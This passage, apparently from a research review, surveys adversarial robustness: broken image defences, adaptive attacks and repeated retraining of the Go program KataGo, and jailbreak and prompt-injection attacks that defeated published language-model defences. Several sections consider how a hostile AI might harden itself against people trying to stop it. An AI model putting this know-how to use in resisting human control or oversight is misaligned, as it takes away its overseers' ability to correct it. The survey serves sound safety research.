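| Gradient search with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Search on the copy that averages the layers | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Average over the random choices | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More averaging, other settings and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Better of this and a second adaptive attack, picture by picture | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The copy made the largest difference on CIFAR10, so the rule for combining layers had also been masking the gradient. The tests used only 100 images, but the drop is far too large to be sampling error.

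The first version of the re-test reported an accuracy near zero, but it contained a serious error. Its attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the allowed change from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the total change could reach 160/255, when the limit was 8/255. The re-testers acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version. They now recommend saving the attacked pictures and checking them with a separate program.

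Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR100 for a stronger version of the network that used all 54 of its layers. Even if that figure holds, it is less than half of the original 48%. He argued that some of the remaining failures shouldn't count, because a lecture audience had given the same wrong answers as the network. The audience saw only two pictures and chose from a short list of categories, so this is weak evidence. Bartoldson and colleagues did find that about a tenth of attacked CIFAR10 pictures no longer fitted their labels, but that is too few to explain a fall from 62% to 11%.

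### What survived

Adversarial training has held up much better. Mądry's network withstood the re-test by Athalye and colleagues, as did a related method whose claimed robustness was much lower. The three best CIFAR10 models on RobustBench in 2021 had robust accuracies between 64% and 67%. The strongest further attacks known at the time lowered those accuracies by at most 0.06 percentage points.

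In 2017, Mądry and colleagues argued that a network trained to resist their gradient search would also resist any other gradient-based attack limited to the same set of changes. The later tests largely support them. Adversarial training does generalize to search programs written after the network was trained. The poor results in earlier sections came from attacks that used a different set of allowed changes, not just a different search method.

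*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but says that it scales poorly with model size and that its protection does not carry over to other threat models. *VanillaBench* finds that the newest robust models are still substantially less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures, though the gap has narrowed.

Defences with mathematical proofs also withstand attacks within the limits their proofs cover. Randomized smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with proofs, so the high failure rate in their study does not apply to such defences.

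*Keep It Real* (2025) attacked defences that compress a picture and reconstruct it before classification. One failed against adaptive attacks because it had masked its gradients, but two that reconstructed realistic-looking pictures lost little accuracy. Attacks using the true gradients of these two were usually the strongest or close to it, which suggests little masking. When attacks changed the pictures more, however, an approximate gradient sometimes worked better than the true one, so the attacks may not have found the changes that would reduce accuracy most.

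### Whether every defence will fall

Zhang and colleagues write that defences without proofs, apart from those based on adversarial training, "all end up broken without exception". This record is good reason to doubt the next such defence until an independent team has attacked it, but it isn't enough to establish that every defence fails or to estimate how many do.

The 41 defences are not a random sample. Croce and colleagues had counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples by the time they described RobustBench. Tramèr and colleagues chose peer-reviewed defences that illustrated different ideas, and left out ones they expected to fail in the same way as another. They reported every defence they chose, including those they only partly broke. Athalye and colleagues reduced this selection by testing all the defences of one type at a single conference, and two of the nine withstood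 the attacks.

Selective publication probably makes the record of re-tested defences look worse. A weak test produces a high robustness figure, which makes a defence more likely to be published and noticed. Failed attacks are also less likely to be published than successful ones. But a defence that nobody has re-tested has not been shown to withstand attackers who know its design.

The attackers also didn't need unforeseen attacks. Nearly all of them stayed within the limits set by the defences' inventors, and from 2020 onwards they mostly used published techniques. Most of the other breaks, like those of 2018, are therefore evidence of weak testing. The same error has appeared in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training pictures. These defences changed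 the gradients and looked safe under fixed attacks, but attacks with simple adaptive changes recovered substantially more. Re-tests of language-model defences have had similar results.

Skilled inventors who wanted to know whether their defences worked often got the wrong answer. A hostile AI could have the same trouble judging its own hardening, unless it were much better at attacking itself than these inventors were at attacking their defences. But most of the successful attackers had the defence's code and weights, which people might not have for an AI that had changed itself. Carlini and Wagner succeeded without the detectors' weights by training substitutes on similar data. Tramèr and colleagues warn that such attacks usually succeed less than half the time and need a substitute very similar to the target.

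## Go programs retrained against their own defeats

Re-tests of image defences usually stop once the defence has failed, but in Go the cycle of attack and repair has lasted longer. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly trained programs to beat KataGo, and both they and KataGo's developer have retrained it to withstand the attacks that worked. The results show how much more robust a very strong system becomes when its weaknesses are repaired one after another.

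### Why Go favours the defender

Tseng, McLean and colleagues chose Go for *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* because robustness ought to be easier to achieve there than in most fields. KataGo plays far better than people, while image classifiers struggle to surpass them. An attacker in Go can only place a stone on an empty point or pass, which leaves at most 362 options per turn, whereas an attacker altering a photograph can change every pixel at once. Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, but a Go program has no such trade-off in principle, because Go is zero-sum and resisting an opponent is part of playing well.

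KataGo learns by playing against itself, which is already a kind of adversarial training. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised versions of self-play provably arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. They expected real self-play to remove at least the weaknesses that are easy to find.

The defenders also knew what to fix. People can understand the ring attack, carry it out themselves, and easily teach a novice to defend against it.

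### How a program found the ring attack

In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. The ring attack, which researchers call the *cyclic attack*, uses this rule. According to the project website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it passes up many chances to do so.

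KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and a search. The network gives a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue. Programmers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions explored before each move. Without search, the version that Wang's team attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player. At 4,096 visits, it was already much stronger than the best humans.

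Wang and colleagues trained the attacking program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, instead of assuming that its opponent would play as it would. These predictions left out KataGo's search, but they took little compute and were usually good enough.

A new attacker network plays almost at random and would lose every game to a strong opponent, so the team started it against an early version of KataGo that used no search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they switched to a later version or gave KataGo more search, up to 131,072 visits.

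The whole training run took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single V100, a common AI chip of the time. Tseng's team later estimated this at 10% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker's 97% win rate was against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The Go expert who learned the attack from the game records also won after giving a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a professional to beat practically any human or machine. He understood the idea well enough to apply it to a different program, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 search visits per move. The attacking program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, partly because it kept predicting the moves that KataGo would have made.

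### Training on known positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was already under way. He added more positions as online players found other forms of the attack, until a few tenths of a percent of the games started this way. According to a comment under the blog post *Go has been un-solved*, two months of this training dramatically changed KataGo's judgement in many ring positions, and the program was still improving.

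The training worked against the original attacker, which soon stopped winning except when KataGo used very little search. Wang's team then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against retrained versions of KataGo, after which the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring, but slightly differently.

Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 version, which had been trained this way for a full year. One of their attackers, again using a ring, won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another used a different strategy, the *gift attack*, and won 91% at 512 visits.

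In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and then needs to capture one stone back. The *superko* rule forbids that move because it would recreate an earlier board position. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost then survives, and KataGo usually loses the game. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under superko rules and one of its network's inputs marks the moves they forbid.

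Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the newer ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng's team then trained one more attacker, which got KataGo to build a larger, oblong ring. This attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

This last attacker also beat the December 2023 version, and at 65,536 visits it won more often than the attacker trained against that version. The weakness to large rings therefore existed before the February repair, which did not remove it.

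Some of the attacks on these retrained versions were simple enough for a person to copy. The expert from Wang's team, Kellin Pelrine, studied the game records and then played without a computer's help. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December version at 512 visits with the first of the new ring attacks, but with the larger ring he beat it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo used a single visit.

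### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu kept the share of ring positions small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games. Tseng and colleagues put robustness first. They started from the version of KataGo that Wang's team had beaten and retrained it with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker further until it could beat the retrained program or had used up its share of compute. They retrained KataGo nine times this way.

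Each round of retraining worked against the attacker it targeted. KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against that attacker at 256 visits, but rarely 100%, even though the attacker was otherwise a weak player. It also kept its resistance to the attackers from all earlier rounds, probably because the old games stayed in its training data. The networks that Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues updated on one image attack after another lost much more of their earlier resistance.

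The ninth repaired program beat every attacker it had trained against. The team then trained the latest attacker further against the ninth program, and the attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

This attacker came from a long line of attackers that had adapted to each repair in turn. To test attackers without that history, the team started two more from earlier points and gave them access only to the final program. One began from a version of Wang's attacker that had not yet learned the ring attack. It developed its own ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, after using less than 5% of the defender's training compute. The other started from the finished ring attacker and won 91%. At 4,096 visits, the two won only 4% and 5%.

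The first of these attackers left many of its stones where KataGo could capture them on the next move. It also got KataGo to build its ring partly out of pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. Such pairs are normally strong because their owner can still connect them if the opponent plays into the gap. At the end, the attacker threatened to split one of these pairs. KataGo connected the pair and lost the entire ring on the next move. Capturing one of the attacker's exposed stones instead would have saved the ring.

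The fifth, sixth and eighth repairs looked the most successful, because the attackers trained against them won few games when the repaired programs used more than a little search. But the attacker from the final round beat all three programs. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers got stuck refining the first method that worked slightly, so their losses were weak evidence that the programs were robust. A defender testing its own repairs can easily mistake a weak attacker for a strong defence, because both keep the attacker's win rate low.

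The retraining also made the program slightly weaker. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the version that had been through all nine rounds.

### A different kind of network

All the Go programs known to be vulnerable probably used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that this design might cause the vulnerability. Such a network could learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that method might fail on large groups.

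To check, Tseng's team trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which lets every part of the board directly influence every other part. With 65,536 visits, it played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals. After further training against the new program, Wang's program won 78% of games against it at the same number of visits. Even without that training, Wang's program won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, although amateurs can beat Wang's program.

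The team also built by hand a position that Black was winning, on a small board 11 points wide. At 512 visits, the transformer program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the team changed one stone to break the ring, the program correctly lowered this to 1.7%. A network needs less of an overview on a small board, so the ring's size is unlikely to explain the mistake. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, but they can't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

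### What the repairs achieved

The table shows how often each attacker won and how much compute it took to train, including the training of any earlier attacker it started from. The attackers always used 600 visits.

| Defending program | Attacker | Attacker's training compute (% of defender's) | Wins at 512 visits (%) | Wins at 4,096 visits (%) | Wins at 65,536 visits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
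| KataGo, June 2022, no repair | Wang's ring attack | 10 | – | 97 | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift attack | 6 | 91 | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new ring attack | 13 | – | 65 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 9 | – | 75 | 56 |
| After nine repairs | attacker from the final round | 26 | – | 59 | 42 |
| After nine repairs | newly trained, from before the ring attack | 5 | 81 | 4 | – |
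| After nine repairs | newly trained, from Wang's ring attack | 9 | 91 | 5 | – |
| Vision transformer | adapted ring attack | 467 | – | – | 78 |

To give the percentages of compute a meaning, Tseng and colleagues define how costly a program $\pi$ is to beat:

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\{C(T):\ \Pr[\pi_T\text{ beats }\pi]\geq 1-p\}$$

Here $T$ is a way of training an attacker, $C(T)$ is the compute it needs, and $\pi_T$ is the attacker it produces, which is not allowed to search more per move than $\pi$ does. With $p=0.5$, the attacker has to win half its games. The minimum compute needed for this can never exceed the compute used to train $\pi$, because repeating that training would produce an equally strong program, which would win about half the time. An attacker therefore has to use well below 100% of that compute to show that it has found a real weakness. An experiment can only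 give an upper limit on the minimum, since somebody may later find an attack that needs less compute.

The 467% for the vision transformer is high mostly because it includes the training of Wang's original attacker, which took four times as many GPU-days as the transformer program. Adapting that attacker took 409 GPU-days, less than the 563 spent on the transformer program. The 26% for the final attacker also includes the training of its predecessors in earlier rounds. Its last round alone took about 1,000 GPU-days, or less than 4% of the defender's total.

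The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. No attacker matched the original 97% win rate at 4,096 visits, and the two newly trained attackers had almost no success against the nine-times-repaired program once it searched that far. More search helped against every attacker, but KataGo needed a larger increase in search to beat the strongest of them than to beat a copy of itself. The final attacker and the one with the larger ring had trained only against programs using up to 512 visits, yet they still won often against programs using 65,536.

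Wang and colleagues found that beating a retrained KataGo took more compute for each gain in win rate, and thought that much more retraining might eventually make attacks impractical. Later results offer only limited support for this. Adapting an attacker to the December 2023 version took about 1,100 GPU-days, but adapting one to the May 2024 version, which had trained on more attacks, took only 293. The team attributes the difference to the slower attacker's long training schedule and to luck in which kind of ring it settled on.

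Repairing KataGo against a known attack took much less compute than training the attacker. The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the attackers in the same rounds took 5,114, about 18 times as much. An attack can therefore take far more compute than the repair, even if it takes little compared with building KataGo. The supply of attacks was the limit in this experiment. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that a program could become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks, and they recommend looking for faster ways to generate them.

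### Why the program does not learn the general idea

All the ring attacks look the same to a person. Whatever the ring's size or position, the defender can capture the stones inside it before the ring falls, and Tseng's team estimates that an amateur would manage this virtually every time. They call a system *human-robust* if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could take over and reliably get a much better result, and none of the defended programs met this standard.

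Wu gave his explanation in a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a blog post about the study. Ring positions vary enormously. The ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and may or may not have a safe internal space. The group inside it can be alive, dead or undecided. Each group can have a different number of empty points beside it, and there can be a ring inside the ring. Fights between ordinary groups are just as varied, but they come up constantly in self-play, so the network learns to handle them reasonably well. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. An attacker finds one or two of the resulting gaps more or less by chance, then concentrates on them and leaves the rest undiscovered.

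This fits the pattern of the repairs, each of which fixed the weaknesses covered in training and left others that the next attacker could find. It also complicates the description of ring attacks as a single family. People have one concept that covers them all, but for the network they may be closer to thousands of separate problems. KataGo's failures against new rings are in one way worse than an image classifier's failure against warping after L∞ training, because KataGo's defenders knew about rings and had trained it on them.

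Wang's team found some evidence of what the training changed inside the network. They compared KataGo's activity on a ring position and on a nearly identical position where a single stone broke the ring. The activity differed strongly in a few parts of the 26th layer and only slightly in the layer before. Adversarial training had changed the activity on the ring position in a similar way at the same place. The network had apparently learned something specific to rings, though not enough to judge them all correctly.

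The gift attack has a different cause, according to Wu. The superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the shape used in the attack regularly appears in real games where it is harmless. When he changed the superko rule in the attack positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. His best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as safe without learning the exception. It misses something only two or three moves ahead, so a moderate amount of search fixes the mistake.

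Both explanations depend on certain positions being rare in self-play. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same strength and habits rarely forces a program to explore positions that both misjudge. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that have approximated unexploitable strategies in the board game Stratego. They did not test either in Go. If they are right about the cause, a different training process might remove the weakness without anyone listing the attacks.

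### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The peer-reviewed version of *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* appeared in 2025 and still concluded that none of the three defences withstood adaptive attacks. The newest KataGo network it covers is from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but the team did not attack them because its software would have needed substantial changes. There seems to be no published attack on these larger networks, so it is uncertain whether KataGo's current version would still lose to a newly trained ring attack.

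KataGo's design may also change soon. The release notes for version 1.16.5, from May 2026, list experimental support for training transformers. The results with the vision transformer give little reason to expect that switching to a transformer would be enough to protect KataGo.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Before the third game, this head start was worth an estimated 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. Some analysts had thought that as many as six stones might be necessary, so KataGo's lead over the best humans in ordinary play may be smaller than many believed. However, Shin was not sure that he could win consistently with two.

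Shin had studied KataGo for months, but the newspaper describes calm play for territory in the deciding game and mentions no ring or similar trick. So the best player in the world needed two extra stones to win by ordinary means, while Pelrine gave an older KataGo bot nine extra stones and still won by attacking its weakness.

### An AI that repairs itself

A hostile AI that trained on its own defeats could end up in the same position as KataGo. After each repair, it would see the known attacks fail, but it might have no way to tell whether it had learned the general idea or only the examples. KataGo did not learn the general idea despite its great strength at ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness will be even harder to achieve in open-ended tasks, where attackers have far more options than the legal moves in Go.

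But KataGo had disadvantages that a hostile AI might not share. The attackers could run its network on any position, as often as they liked, and play against a copy that never learned from the games. Losing thousands of practice games used up only computing time. A program that changed while the attacker was still practising would be a harder target, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this kind as future work. A hostile AI could also try to keep copies of itself out of its opponents' hands, but attackers don't always need access to the exact program. The attacker from the final round won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's official retrained version from December 2023, even though neither it nor the attackers it developed from had trained against any of the official retrained versions.

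KataGo also can't reason about being attacked. It evaluates positions and chooses moves, and nobody can explain a trick to it in words. One of the newly trained attackers passes on each of its first few turns, which no serious player would do. A person would suspect that something was wrong, but KataGo can't treat an opponent's strange behaviour as a warning. An AI that could read an account of the ring attack, or work out why it had lost, might be able to correct for many variants at once.

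## Language models trained on known attacks and faced with new ones

Unlike KataGo, language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can reason about attacks in words. Their developers also train them on known attacks, which take two main forms. In a *jailbreak*, a user's input makes the model do something it was trained to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone places text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as an instruction.

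### Stating a threat model for text

The usual limits on changes to pixels are crude, but a program can check them instantly. Text has no equivalent limit, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting every word can preserve it. A jailbreaker also doesn't have to stay close to any original text.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, point out a problem for adversarial training, which needs a set of allowed changes to the input. For text, the set would have to contain every rewording that leaves the right answer the same. Developers can use their safety rules to judge one rewritten request at a time, but they have no efficient way to search through all of them. They therefore train models against known attacks, and attackers find new ones.

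Sometimes the right answer is unclear. If a model refuses a harmful request, the user can ask more and more general questions about the same topic until they reach one the model should answer. Zaremba and colleagues report that even human judges often disagree about whether a reply breaks the rules. Tramèr and colleagues had a similar problem with handwritten digits, where a large enough change turned a 3 into a 5.

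Searching for the worst text is also hard. An attacker can change a pixel gradually and follow the gradient, but text consists of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), with nothing halfway between one token and another. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ possible 20-token strings. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) says that one well-known gradient method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a single 20-token string. It adds that expert humans routinely do better than automated attacks. A defence can therefore pass an automated test only because the search was poor.

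### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr's team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had helped to defeat many of the image defences. They tested twelve published defences for language models with four kinds of search. One followed gradients, one used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), and one had a language model rewrite its most promising attempts. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. The team used only the methods that seemed most promising against each defence. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

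Three of the twelve defences involved training a model on attacks. Circuit Breakers is a defence against jailbreaks, and the new attacks succeeded against it 100% of the time on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. StruQ is meant to stop injected text from making a model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task, but the attacks succeeded in every case tested. MetaSecAlign protects *agents*, which are language models that can take actions such as sending emails. Its inventors had reported that the static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, succeeded 2% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

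MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the two shows what the training achieved. In Nasr's own tests, the training cut the success rate of a static attack from 35% to 5%, but that of the adaptive search only from 100% to 96%. It also raised the median number of queries the search needed to find its first successful attack from 14 to 37, which is still very few.

The table gives the automated search's success rate (%) on AgentDojo for four models, with and without added defences. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The next four defences are filters that look for attacks. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and checks whether it still attempts the same actions.

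| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 75 | 100 | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 99 | 47 | 99 | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95 | 69 | 100 | 99 |
| Protect AI | 90 | 81 | 94 | 94 |
| PIGuard | 71 | 49 | 61 | 64 |
| PromptGuard | 94 | 75 | 99 | 95 |
| Model Armor | 90 | 56 | 82 | 82 |
| MELON | 89 | 71 | 95 | 84 |

PIGuard lowered the attack success rate most for three of the four models, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. GPT-5 Mini was the hardest model to attack. The static attack never succeeded against it, with or without an added defence, so testing with that attack alone would have made it look perfectly safe.

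The automated search and the human participants both attacked the same 29 combinations of model, defence and task. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each combination and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

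Single human attempts usually failed. In the challenges with an added defence, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 or GPT-5 Mini. Such a low rate offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{300}\approx 95\%$$

Attackers can make those 300 attempts against a chatbot. People trying to stop a hostile AI might get only a few, and if each had a 1% chance of success, they would probably all fail.

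Nasr and colleagues compare this to image models, where training on a fixed set of attacks also generalized badly, unlike Mądry's method of computing new attacks throughout training. Most of the newly defeated defences set no limit on an attack's wording, so the successful attacks fell within their threat models. The three trained defences generalized poorly from the attacks used in training to other attacks they were supposed to stop.

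### Larger models

A more capable model might be better at recognising a new attack as a version of an old one. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, looked for this effect in models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models were classifiers that decided, for example, whether an email was spam, and the attacks added a short string of tokens to the text.

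Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. When models judged film reviews, the attack nearly always succeeded against the smallest one and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it under 5%. The training also protected the models against a weaker attack that they had not trained on.

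Howe's team then moved the added string, which had been at the end of the text during training. When it appeared 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it appeared at the beginning, a slightly bigger change, no model of any size tested resisted it reliably. A person would see the same trick in all three positions, much as people see one idea behind all the ring attacks in Go.

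The team also compared what each side has to spend. Let $D$ be the compute that the defender uses for adversarial training and $A$ the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. On the spam task, the results for each model roughly followed

$$A\propto D^{s}$$

with $s$ below 1 at every size. If $s$ were 0.5, the defender would have to quadruple its compute to make the attacker double theirs. Against attacks that differed from those in training, the exponent was even worse for the defender. Larger models did shift the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking could eventually cost more than defending if this trend continues. That is a long extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters.

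### Training on disturbed inner states

A developer can't list every input that would make a model fail, but might be able to produce the failure from inside. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide a network into two parts. The first part, $f$, turns the input into a list of inner activations, and the second part, $g$, turns these into an answer. Ordinary adversarial training changes the input, whereas *latent adversarial training* changes the activations:

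$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\leq\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Researchers hope that a model's internal activations represent concepts, so that a small perturbation to them has the same effect as some input nobody has thought of. The search for perturbations can also reach internal states that no real input would produce, so in that respect the model trains against a stronger attack than it would actually face.

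The method worked best on images. Casper's team tested it on ImageNet photographs with 18 attacks that the networks had not trained on, taken from the benchmark that Kaufmann and colleagues later revised. They plotted the best robustness at each level of ordinary accuracy and measured the area under the curve. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Ordinary adversarial training made most of the networks that received it less robust to the 18 attacks than they had been before.

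The gain was much smaller for text. When a classifier had to recognise injury descriptions that people had deliberately disguised, latent training improved the equivalent area by only 1.1% more than the ordinary method. The team also tested how well each method removed unwanted text and *trojans*, hidden responses set off by a particular trigger, from the text generator Llama 2 7B. Latent training did at least as well as the ordinary method on unwanted text. On trojans, it did better with one dataset and worse with the other, and in some runs both methods entrenched the trojans. The team did not test jailbreaks.

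Later work refines this idea. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a version that targets the disturbances at particular harmful behaviours. *Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes simulating the inner state of a jailbroken model without using any known jailbreak. If such a method worked well, a hostile AI could use it to prepare for attacks that people had not yet invented. But working on inner states doesn't guarantee robustness. Circuit Breakers also does this, and Nasr's team defeated it completely.

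### More computation at answer time

*Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether writing more made the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models harder to attack. They did not train the models on the attacks or tell them what kind to expect, so the experiment tests resistance to unfamiliar attacks better than most.

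In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage, which the attacker controlled and used to try to elicit a particular wrong answer. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for an attack of any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. More reasoning also reduced the success rate of instructions hidden in web pages to zero in most settings.

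The team also asked forty expert testers to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels between were all close to 16, so the improvement was not steady. Attacks that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Extra reasoning roughly halved the attackers' success by both measures, but even at the highest level testers needed only about 23 attempts on average to find a successful attack.

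An automated attacker that could rephrase harmful requests freely succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning tested. Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguity more than weak defences, because the attacker often found a wording that the model's rules arguably allowed it to answer. In their account, reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already knows to an unusual case, but can't supply a missing rule or clarify a vague one. This limit might matter less to a hostile AI, which would be protecting its own aims rather than interpreting a company's policy.

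An attacker can also target the model's reasoning. Zaremba's team found an attack that made the models think less, and it worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that extra reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but only when the intermediate steps are hidden. When an attacker could see the steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust, probably because a longer text gives the model more chances to reveal something its final answer would leave out.

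*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps a model resist an attack more when the attack's components resemble the model's training data. In the paper's experiments, models that were already robust gained the most, and differences in model size did not explain the result. If so, reasoning would build on what a model had learned from earlier attacks, and would help least against an attack made of wholly unfamiliar parts.

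### Old techniques in new combinations

Researchers disagree about how often attacks have wholly unfamiliar parts. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) argues that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old techniques. If so, defenders would have much less work, because a model that had properly learned twenty techniques might cope with all 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three that they make. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* also relies on this kind of generalization, in which a model that knows the parts of an attack can apply its security instructions to a new combination of them.

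Nasr and colleagues provide some support for this, as they report that existing attack ideas were enough to defeat all twelve defences. But the same result shows that familiar ideas can still get past a defence trained on attacks. Tramèr and Boneh's image networks likewise did worse against mixtures of attacks they had trained on.

A record of past attacks also can't rule out a new technique. In Go, a defender who had studied every ring attack would still have been unprepared for the gift attack. The recombination hypothesis may well describe most jailbreakers, because recombining old techniques has been enough so far. If defenders learned to handle the combinations, attackers would have more reason to look for something new.

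### Repair after the first successful attack

If some attacks will always get through, a developer can try to learn from each one quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024) with six jailbreak strategies and three language models, each protected by a filter that screens the user's input. The developer sees a few successful attacks from each strategy. Another language model then writes about 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, and the developer retrains the filter on these and on harmless requests.

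The best of the five methods tested needed only one example per attack strategy. It reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same form as the example, and by 93.6% for altered forms that the filter had not seen. A success rate of 50% would therefore fall to 0.2% in the first case and 3.2% in the second. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. Generating more artificial examples greatly affected the results.

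The altered forms were still versions of the same six strategies. One used a different code to disguise requests, and another filled the prompt with more examples. The 93.6% therefore measures how well the filter generalizes within a strategy, and Peng's team did not test the filter on a seventh strategy. They also devised the alterations themselves to imitate how attackers adapt. An opponent who studied the updated filter might do better, as Nasr's team did against similar filters.

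Even so, a repair that needs only one example per strategy is much faster than KataGo's was. As in Go, repairing a known weakness takes far less compute than finding it. The method assumes that the developer can recognise a successful attack afterwards and that some delay is acceptable. A company with millions of users can tolerate one successful jailbreak. A hostile AI could use the same method against attacks it had survived or seen work on other systems.

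### Checks outside the model

Some defences don't depend on the model recognising an attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three secret codes in its instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them, with ten attempts per round. The attacker used earlier replies to improve its next attempts, but each attack was a single message. Five defences relied on written rules, marked text or screening of the input. None had failed completely after 25 rounds, but all eventually did, the first after 39 rounds and the last after 277.

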